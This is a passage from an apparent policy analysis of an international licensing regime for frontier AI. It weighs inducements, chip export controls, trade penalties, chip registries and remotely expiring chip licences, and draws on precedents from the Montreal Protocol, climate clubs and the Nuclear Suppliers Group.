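#### Chips and cloud computing

A recipient can use computing power to train a small model, adapt a large one or run an existing one. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could pool computers, much as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or that governments and companies could subsidise cloud services. A cloud subsidy avoids the cost of a new data centre, and the provider can adjust it as needs change.

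Chips are of little use without electricity and people who know how to use them. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access when Dennis and colleagues wrote. For some countries, internet cables and power lines would be worth more than computing credits.

#### Models and tests

Access to models costs less to provide, though users in poor countries may still find it expensive. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That was about 21% of $1,145, the World Bank's upper limit on average annual income per person for a low-income country. A regime could subsidise access for hospitals and schools, or pay local developers to adapt models to languages that the big companies neglect.

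Access is only useful as a payment if a state would not get it anyway. Anyone can already download open-weight models, and companies sell access to other models almost everywhere. In the participation constraint, a benefit that a state receives whether or not it joins the regime raises *I* and *O* equally and leaves its decision unchanged. Members would have to offer something better than the market does, or withhold what the market now provides. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could abuse withholding by restricting a technology and then offering to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

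Testing might be a better inducement for small states. Members could ask an international institute to test whether a model works safely in their hospitals or gives dangerous answers in their languages. The institute could reserve routine tests and advice for members, but it should share urgent warnings with non-members too, because an accident in a non-member state could spread.

#### Money

Many governments might prefer cash, because they can spend it on whatever they need. Dennis and colleagues discuss taxing AI companies to increase foreign aid, buying shares in them for an international fund, and the Windfall Clause, under which companies would commit now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. Companies give up little by committing early, but their shareholders may resist when large payments come due.

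Existing programmes are small. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. The Montreal Protocol's fund received more than a hundred times as much for a three-year period. Foreign aid is not an encouraging precedent, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

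#### A place in a joint project

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. It estimates that a leading training run could cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the computers for it more than $20 billion, too much for almost any of these countries alone. Members would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models, and the right to license them might depend on how much each member had contributed.

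A licensing regime could offer a place in such a project to a country that gave up its own. France or South Korea would keep its engineers at work and have some say over the results. Poorer countries would gain less unless they could join without paying a full share. Abecassis and colleagues leave this possibility open by suggesting different levels of participation.

The same project could also make licensing harder to negotiate. If a group of mid-sized economies could build good models without the United States, its members would have less to fear from staying outside an American-led regime, so they would need a larger payment to join.

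#### Rival offers

Competition between the United States and China has a similar effect. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) promotes a Chinese proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and criticises export controls. O'Keefe expects his scheme to compete with Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions. If Kenya can get computers from China without accepting inspections, an offer that requires inspections is worth less to it.

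American offers also serve American interests. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. It also favours data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States. These deals might make a limit on training easier to accept, but they might also confirm the suspicion that the limit is there to protect an American lead.

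#### China and the United States

None of these offers is likely to be enough for China, because subsidised access to a rival's models would not make up for losing the chance to catch up. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them, but expect this to be politically difficult. China would probably ask for limits on American developers and a share of control, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would provide.

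The United States may itself need persuading. In 1994 developing countries gave up much of their power over seabed mining to attract the United States and other industrial states to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but the United States still did not join. Poorer countries could offer it access to their markets or permission for inspections, but an administration that rejects global governance of AI in principle may refuse any offer.

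### Do payments reward threats?

If a state can earn money by threatening to host unlicensed developers, others may start making the same threat. North Korea is the usual example of this risk. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed after about eight years, with the reactors unfinished, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The deal had halted plutonium production at the country's main site for several years, but it also showed that a nuclear programme could win substantial concessions.

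Payments can encourage the activity they are meant to reduce, even when nobody makes a threat. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could sell carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some factories apparently produced extra refrigerant to get them. If an AI regime paid governments for every training run they cancelled, some would soon plan runs just to collect the payment for cancelling them.

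The Montreal fund reduced this problem by paying only for costs it could check. It also refused to pay for converting CFC equipment that companies had installed after July 1995, so nobody could profit by building a new plant and asking for money to replace it. An AI regime could set a similar cutoff date before negotiations began and pay nothing for data centres that governments announced later.

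Compensating a state for a real loss is different from paying it to drop a threat. If a licensing body delayed a model that Zambia's clinics needed, Zambia could ask for medical help without blackmailing anyone. A useful test is whether the state would suffer the loss even if it had never threatened to stay out of the licensing system. Some cases will be mixed, because a government with a real loss can still exaggerate it.

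### What if someone breaks the promise?

A state that gives up its own AI programme may come to depend on the provider that promised it access. Dennis and colleagues warn that if the provider later withdraws, the state could be worse off than if it had never accepted the offer. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, which had promised to respect its borders, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

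American policy on chips has also been unreliable. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups with different access to advanced chips. By May the Trump administration intended to repeal it before it took effect, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). A government that had negotiated for better access under the rule would have had to start again within months. Users abroad who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had even less warning.

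The Montreal Protocol is unusually explicit that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" money and technology from rich ones. If these do not arrive, a country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations. Members consider the case at their next meeting, and until that meeting nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

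An AI treaty could not safely excuse unpaid states from its limits on training. A country that uses too much CFC for a year does limited damage, but one that ignores a training limit for that long might produce a dangerous model and publish it. It would be safer to keep the limit in place and let an unpaid state suspend its financial contributions or delay less urgent duties. The leading states could also deposit several years of payments with a neutral institution, so that a new government in one of them could not stop the payments immediately.

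The recipient may also break its promise. Regular instalments protect the payer, because a state that expelled its inspectors would lose the next payment. The payer is safer providing hosted models and cloud computing, which it can easily cut off, while the recipient is safer with chips in its own data centre. A mix of the two could give each side some protection.

### Could sharing spread the danger?

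India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. O'Keefe fears that a state might similarly join an international AI agreement, receive chips and model weights, and then leave with both. He therefore thinks the benefits must be generous enough to attract members but of little use to a state that defects.

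Sharing could also intensify competition. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that a state too far behind to compete might join an AI race if shared technology narrowed the gap. Having more developers at the frontier could then increase the pressure to release models before testing them properly.

Some offers carry much less of this risk. Cash can buy chips only if someone will sell them, and a tool for reading X-rays is little help in designing a weapon. A developer that keeps a powerful model on its own machines can limit what users do with it and watch for misuse. Cloud companies may be able to recognise large training runs without seeing exactly what a customer is doing. Dennis and colleagues also mention controls built into the chips, but think these still need a lot of research.

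The danger of giving a state chips depends on the treaty's threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about chip performance, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a regime with that threshold could give them to a national university without much risk of it training a model above the limit. The same chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. A regime with this lower threshold would take more away from less advanced states and so owe them more compensation, but it could not safely compensate them with chips unless it also controlled how the states used them.

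## Enforcement by withholding chips and markets

States that want a licensing regime can also penalize those that stay outside it. They can refuse to sell chips to outsiders, or refuse to buy what outsiders produce with unlicensed AI. The Montreal Protocol combined a trade ban with payments, but a large enough penalty could get a state to join without any payment.

### How a penalty changes the choice

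If members impose a penalty *T* on a state that stays out, the participation constraint becomes

I + p ≥ O − T

A state that would lose 5 by joining will join without being paid if it would lose 6 by being excluded.

A state that complies to avoid the penalty still ends up 5 worse off than before the regime existed, whereas a payment of 5 would have made up its loss. Its government therefore has good reason to vote against the penalty. If it loses that vote, it can look for other suppliers and leave the regime once it would lose less than 5 from being excluded.

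The penalty depends on which countries take part. Suppose the state would lose 12 if all its trading partners excluded it, and that the loss is proportional to the members' share of its trade. The state joins if the loss from staying out would exceed 5. Members with half of its trade can impose a loss of 6, which is enough to make it join, but members with 30% can impose only 3.6, so it stays out. The break-even share is 5/12, or about 42%.

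If many states are in this position, they may all stay out if the club is small and all join if it is large. If a few states with large markets joined at the start, that could be enough to bring in the others.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus modelled such a club in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Every country benefits when any country cuts its carbon emissions, so each would like the others to bear the cost. In Nordhaus's club, members agree to charge at least a set price for emissions and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members.

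Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and estimated what each would gain or lose by joining a climate club. He then had a computer search for stable clubs, in which no region would do better by changing its decision. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%.

Without a tariff, the only stable clubs made minimal emissions cuts. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in almost everyone. At $50 it took about 5%, and at $100 even 10% was not enough to sustain a large club. By analogy, a penalty large enough to get a state to accept safety tests for AI models may be far too small to get it to accept a strict cap on training.

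These tariffs could be low because they applied to all goods. Nordhaus thought a tariff on only the carbon content of imports would be complicated and too weak. A ban on importing only AI products would also be weak, since many less advanced states export few of them.

In Nordhaus's model, moderate tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep customers. Members therefore have little reason to exempt outsiders. A ban on chip exports, by contrast, costs the members' own companies sales. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted trade law changed to forbid retaliation.

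### Closing markets to uncertified states

The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would rely on its members to refuse AI products from uncertified states, and perhaps to withhold chips from those states. In the strictest version, a state must have both restrictions in its own law to get and keep a certificate. A certified government would then have a reason to penalize uncertified states even if it would rather keep trading with them.

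The closest working example is the Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries whose rules are weak. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That is encouraging for a scheme that certifies states, although they concede that it is hard to measure how much laundering the rules prevent. Trade restrictions would also be harder to enforce for AI, because a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to write a piece of software, whereas a bank can usually see which country a payment comes from.

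How much exclusion would hurt depends on what a country sells. India earns a great deal from selling software and business services to American and European companies, so it could lose a large industry. Zambia mostly exports copper. A ban on every good that someone had used AI to produce might include copper from a mine that schedules its trucks with an uncertified model. That would be a severe penalty, but almost impossible to police. A ban on AI products alone would be easier to police, but it would hardly affect Zambia and would put little pressure on most small states.

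### Would the large members carry it out?

Trager and colleagues expect national laws to make enforcement the default, but American experience suggests that a government can stop enforcing such laws quite easily. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing for the Commerce Department, announced that it would not enforce its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's rule on chips and model weights. The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, but no one applied it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), American industry and allied governments had protested against it.

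The strictest version of the certification scheme would also be hard to enforce against its largest members. Suppose the United States stopped enforcing the restrictions because a friendly government had asked for chips. The organization would have to withdraw the American certificate, and every other member would then have to bar American AI. Few could do so, because they depend on American models and chips. The threat of losing a certificate would probably keep Portugal compliant, but it would be much less credible against the United States.

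Governments that withhold chips also have to consider their own companies. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), which is based on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts, describes the argument that restricting sales could cost American firms billions of dollars and lead excluded countries to help pay for rival industries. Supporters of wider sales cite controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign competitors grow. Others would restrict AI exports to a small group of close allies, or trade access for concessions. A licensing regime would need to trade access for concessions, since chips work as an incentive only if a state can get them by complying.

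The United States has shown that it will restrict chip exports when it sees a threat from China, but also that it will relax those restrictions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to send Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips to China. The bureau now considers each application on its merits. According to the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory also has to check every shipment. China did not have to accept any safety standard for frontier models in return.

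The United States might still enforce an international standard. An administration that had helped write it might see enforcement as a way to protect American companies from cheaper, less careful competitors. But other members would be relying on a US policy that has changed direction more than once in two years.

### Is the penalty legal?

Trager and colleagues think trade law would probably allow the restrictions. World Trade Organization rules let a government restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as it does not discriminate unjustifiably or use safety to disguise protectionism. Judges would ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. An agreed international standard would help answer these questions. How far existing trade law covers AI is still debatable.

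A dispute over shrimp is a close precedent. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries unless it had certified that their fishing fleets protected sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its appeal judges accepted that a ban could depend on how foreigners caught the shrimp, but they ruled against this one because the United States had insisted on essentially its own methods and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. The United States then began to accept foreign programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised ban.

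An AI club would therefore be safer if it accepted any national system that met the agreed standard and offered every state the same chance to qualify. A rule that required each country to copy American law, or that gave allies an easier route, would be much more vulnerable. A ban on copper from a mine that used an unlicensed scheduling program would also be much more vulnerable, because it would be hard to show that the ban protected anyone.

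Governments can also invoke their essential security interests. The relevant clause applies only under certain conditions, such as a war or another emergency in international relations, and a WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review whether these existed. The United States maintains that each government judges its own security, and it rejected a 2022 ruling against its steel tariffs. The WTO has no working appeal court, so a losing member can stall a case indefinitely. Trade law is unlikely to stop a determined club, but a plausible legal argument would make it easier for hesitant governments to join.

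### Who can withhold chips

A club that cannot police software might still control chips. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, according to Belfield, so exporters could restrict AI chips without affecting cars or telephones. The table lists the main suppliers outside China at several steps of production.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
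| Software for designing chips | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others | Mostly the United States |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany |
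| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

If a component has only one supplier, that supplier's government can hold up production for everyone else. Germany is not among Belfield's five supplier states, but ASML cannot build its most advanced machines without mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

The United States has more power over this supply chain than its factories alone would give it. Chipmakers everywhere use American software and equipment, and the United States claims legal authority over many advanced chips made abroad with them. Morrison Foerster notes that this claim still applies worldwide under the November 2026 rule. The other supplier countries could challenge it, but their companies also need American technology and customers.

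### American chip licences in late 2026

Even before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever those companies operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the controls to renting chips as well as buying them.

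An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in American export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 750 of them perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. They would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

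The licence requirement can also apply long after a sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that starts renting enough of its existing chips to a Chinese customer must get American permission. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

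WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal power to make this rule, since the bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its regulations. The bureau's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule is interim, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

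The clearest example of what an importer might fear is the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which exempts shipments to American-owned companies there if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted to users the controls are meant to exclude, but the rule also favours foreign ownership of these countries' computing power.

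Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. It warns that Israeli chip designers without existing approval will face immediate disruption at the factories that make their chips.

The United States also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or downgrade their status in its export controls. These measures closely resemble the combined import and export penalties that Trager and colleagues proposed, except that one government writes the standard and decides who has met it. They suggest that a large state might be willing to use such penalties, but not that the United States would let an international body decide when to use them.

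### Chinese chips

Belfield judged in 2024 that China was far from having an independent chip supply, but this now looks less certain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in important areas such as lithography, and another that some domestic chips are approaching recent Western designs.

The number of chips matters as well as their quality. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That was far too few for China's whole industry, but 200,000 chips would fill almost seven of the 29,000-chip installations described earlier, each able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if the chips were linked efficiently and performed as well as those assumed there. Huawei's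 chips were somewhat weaker, so the real number of installations would be lower. Withholding foreign chips can limit how many very large models China trains, but it can no longer be relied on to keep Chinese developers below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Winter-Levy judged in December 2024 that China could not make enough chips for itself and was therefore unlikely to export many to other countries. He also noted that running a finished model may need fewer cutting-edge chips than training one. Chinese suppliers could therefore become competitive first among customers who only want to run models, a group that includes most less advanced states.

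Suppose a state would lose 5 units by joining the regime and 6 by being excluded from chips and markets. If a Chinese company can replace a third of what the state loses through exclusion, staying out loses it only 4, so it doesn't join. The members could reduce this risk by bringing China into the regime, but China would want something in return. They could also sell chips generously enough that few countries look for another supplier, but they could then only rarely threaten to cut off supply.

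Strict controls may speed up the search for alternatives. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls encourage the target to innovate and very loose ones let evasion continue. According to Winter-Levy, Saudi Arabia responded to American restrictions partly by forming joint ventures with Chinese companies. It also invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

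### Diverted chips and free models

Belfield described diversion as "relatively small and insignificant", partly on the basis of 2023 work by the researchers Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. Their later report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because so little smuggling can be observed directly. The central estimate was 140,000 chips, enough for almost five installations of 29,000. That is too many to ignore, even though smuggled chips scattered among many buyers are much less useful than one large cluster.

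Importing governments can help reduce chip diversion. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such cooperation would also help an international regime, but a country that feels unfairly excluded has less reason to offer it.

Open-weight models also weaken the penalty. A member state can stop selling chips to Kenya and cut off access to models on its own servers, but Kenyan companies can keep copying and running open-weight models without a licence. Exclusion would deny Kenya future chips and future closed models, and how much that matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

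Users still need hardware to run a model, so chips would keep some of their value as leverage. But running a model for a ministry takes far fewer chips than training one. A ban strict enough to prevent such use would have to cover small purchases and older chips, and would then harm universities and hospitals more than it hindered a frontier developer.

### How a threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold loses some of its meaning as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, a task that takes C₀ today will take

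C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a task that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need 10²⁶ / 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years. Developers could then build, far below the threshold, models as capable as those that just reach it today.

Estimates of *g* vary. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is a yearly factor of 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about four. The table shows what different rates imply after three years, using the earlier assumptions about chip performance.

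| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP for a task that takes 10²⁶ today | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 5,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,100 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10²³ | About 200 |

The choice of rate greatly affects the project's cost. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 5,000 chips would cost about $155 million, which would strain many governments' budgets, while 200 would cost about $6 million, which a medium-sized university could consider.

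Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their estimates leave out gains from later training and from giving a finished model more time to work on a problem. The real fall may therefore be faster. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past improvement appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly. A country with a few hundred chips may therefore benefit less than the table suggests. It also has to learn the new methods, which leading companies increasingly keep secret.

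The same formula gives a rough measure of what withholding chips achieves. If a task takes 29,000 chips today and an excluded state has only *n*, the state will have to wait about

log(29,000 / n) / log g

years before it can do the same task in the same time. For 1,000 chips the wait is about three years when *g* is 3, almost six when it is 1.8 and two when it is 5.3. Withholding chips delays a state, in other words, and the delay is shorter if it finds more chips. By the time it catches up, the frontier will have moved on. That may be enough if the purpose is to keep an advantage over rivals. It is not enough if the purpose is to prevent a particular dangerous ability from spreading.

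Ansari notes that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. If this continues, a fixed threshold that covers three models this year will later cover many ordinary ones, while some dangerous models fall below it. Regulators could raise the threshold to save work or lower it to keep tracking the same abilities, but a single number cannot do both. Lowering it would also make enforcement harder, because the club would eventually have to track clusters of a few hundred chips instead of tens of thousands. Regulators could add tests of what models can do, but inspectors would need to know that a model exists before they could test it.

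### Registries, location checks and expiring licences

Export controls mostly work at the moment of sale. Several proposals would let a licensing body keep some control over chips afterwards.

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from the factory until the chip is destroyed. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could be enough to start one. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips against the records. If a chip were missing, its last registered owner would have to explain why.

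A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded question from a trusted server. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The strictest controls are licences that expire. Each chip has an allowance of computation, which a regulator periodically renews by sending a signed code. If no code arrives, the chip slows down or stops. In one proposal, it falls to 1% of its normal performance. Another design would spread 10,000 small locks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. The total of about 400 million would be 0.5% of the number in an H100, so space is not the main obstacle.

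Ansari rates 20 such measures by how close they are to use. The ratings are one author's reading of published research, and secret work could be further along, but their general pattern is still useful to anyone drafting a treaty.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections, export controls, power monitoring, cloud companies' records |
| Near-term | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
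| Needs research | Counters that measure training compute, proof of how a model was trained, expiring licences |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve |

The technologies that would best support a treaty among rivals are mostly the least ready. A government can already order a company to report its training compute, but another government has no reliable way to confirm the figure from the chips. Nvidia's H100 has security features that might help, though when Ansari wrote, they did not yet work across the many linked chips needed for a frontier model.

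Inspections are the important exception because they are available now. They suit a treaty well, though they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a data centre continuously. A regime could begin with inspectors, a registry and electricity records, and add stronger checks on chips later. Its members would have less certainty than the more ambitious designs are meant to provide, but it could start before those designs are ready.

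Waiting is also risky, because suppliers may lose the power to insist on controls in chips. Ansari cites estimates that building in these controls would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If serious work had begun in April 2026, the controls would therefore be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari judges that manufacturing will be too dispersed for suppliers to insist on them by about 2032 on a pessimistic estimate and 2036 on an optimistic one, which leaves little time to spare.

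The locks would not have to be unbreakable. A state with excellent laboratories could probably defeat them on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be expensive and might leave evidence. Ansari compares this to nuclear safeguards, which aim to reveal cheating rather than make it physically impossible. The locks would be of little use if someone had compromised the whole production line.

### Who could switch the chips off

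An expiring licence would give less advanced states a new reason to refuse. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones, but if those also need a code from abroad every month, its hospitals and banks could lose the use of computers they have already paid for. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 cut foreign users off from a model they were renting, and remote control would make it possible to cut them off from hardware they own as well.

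Even a rumour of such control can drive buyers away. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoor risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The episode gave Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips, and other importers could also decide to avoid American ones.

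International nuclear inspectors cannot switch off a member's reactors from Vienna. Ansari therefore treats remote disablement as politically speculative, apart from any engineering questions. In Ansari's view, an arrangement that gives one country that power will fail politically however good the technology is.

The main reply is that several governments could share control. Each would hold a digital key, and a chip would accept a renewal only if enough governments had signed it. If nine governments hold keys and all nine must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If five must sign, a shutdown takes five refusals, and if two must sign, it takes eight. An importer worried about the United States should therefore want renewals to need few signatures and some keys to belong to other countries that depend on imported chips.

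A system of shared control for large training runs would offer Malaysia or Brazil more protection than they have now, provided the chipmaker could not secretly bypass it. Publishing the designs for the security parts would let other countries check them, although those countries would also have to check that the factory had followed the designs. Nobody has built a working system of this kind, and its designers would still have to decide what happens when a government loses its key or fails to answer.

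The regime could also exempt most chips by requiring renewals only for clusters large enough to train a model above the licensing threshold. A hospital's server would then keep working through any dispute. Exempting most chips would be easier with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP than with one of 10²⁴, which a few hundred chips can reach.

Shared control would require the United States to give up more than importers would. It could no longer disable chips on its own, and importers would probably also want limits on its freedom to refuse new sales. Without those limits, a country could share control over the chips in its data centres but still be unable to buy replacements.

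## Going ahead without the objecting states

The fourth premise of the blocking argument is that the other states will not start a licensing regime without the objector. If they do, the objector may join a regime it would have voted against, because otherwise it would stay outside while the members trade chips and models mainly with one another.

### When the status quo disappears

In *Ruling the world*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber (2000) argues that some states join international institutions voluntarily even though this leaves them worse off than before, because staying outside would be worse still. This contradicts the common assumption that a state that joins voluntarily must be better off. The losers' partners have what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power". According to the book's synopsis on the lending site Hoopla, many of these partners would go on benefiting even if the losers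 opted out.

The following invented payoffs show how this could work for AI licensing.

| | No regime | Regime with the outsider | Regime without the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Outsider | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Under unanimity, the outsider votes no and keeps its 10. If the founders can start alone, they will, because 14 is better than 10. The outsider can then no longer have 10, so it joins and gets 5 rather than staying out and getting 3. The founders do not pay it anything, and they need not intend to hurt it.

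The threat to go ahead without the outsider depends as much on the founders' payoff of 14 as on the outsider's payoff of 3. Suppose the outsider could attract so many unlicensed developers that a regime without it would be worth only 9 to the founders. The founders would then prefer no regime, and the outsider could safely ignore the threat.

One of Gruber's main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada had a free-trade agreement from 1989, which gave Canadian exporters an advantage over Mexican ones in the American market. Mexico then asked for its own agreement. Gruber argues that Mexico would have preferred the situation before 1989 but could no longer return to it. However, Mexico's government was already cutting tariffs and may have wanted free trade anyway. Signing a treaty doesn't show whether a state joined reluctantly or eagerly, so it is hard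 to tell how often Gruber is right.

*Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance's review of the book, praises its insight into why states join but disputes its explanation for the decline of balancing, in which weaker states band together against a stronger one. Balancing is a real possibility in AI. Mexico had no trading partner comparable to the United States, but a country excluded from an American-led club can turn to China. The outsider stays out if Chinese supplies raise its payoff from 3 to 6, or if it can build the technology itself.

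### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

After India's 1974 nuclear test, seven countries that exported nuclear technology (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting privately in London. In 1978 they published common conditions for their exports. They did not need the consent of India or any other buyer. The group could also include France, an important supplier that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

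The group later grew and tightened its rules. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless inspectors could check all of that state's nuclear sites. India would not allow this, because some of its sites made material for weapons.

Brazil looks like one of Gruber's reluctant joiners. For decades it had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it joined the suppliers' group in 1996 and the treaty in 1998. But exclusion was only one of its reasons for joining, since it had also returned to civilian rule in 1985 and ended its nuclear rivalry with Argentina.

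India held out, building reactors based on the Canadian design it already had and testing weapons again in 1998. By 2008 its exclusion had left it short of uranium, and its reactors were running well below capacity. But the suppliers then changed their rules. The United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exemption that let India buy civilian reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree, after India repeated its promise not to test. India was able to wait 34 years for the change because it could make most of the technology itself.

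China continued to sell reactors to Pakistan after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, claiming that an earlier agreement covered the sales. Other members objected but could not stop them.

In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which other countries had founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Pakistan applied a week later. China insisted that members first agree on criteria for states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India's application stalled. Because the group decides by consensus, whichever country got in first could have vetoed the other. The founders had avoided giving buyers a veto, but the consensus rule let one member keep out a state that most of the others wanted.

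### Three tiers for chips

The American chip rule of January 2025 was the nearest thing to a unilateral licensing regime for AI. It let 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries could expect a refusal. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, were each limited to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, not counting small orders and sales to approved companies.

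Under the earlier assumptions about chip performance, 50,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. The limit would therefore have let a middle-tier country train a large model but not keep up with American companies that were planning much larger data centres.

A middle-tier government could double its limit from 50,000 chips to 100,000 by signing an agreement with the United States that accepted its terms on security and export controls. This was very close to Gruber's choice, because with or without an agreement, the country could no longer have what it had before, which for many countries was no limit at all.

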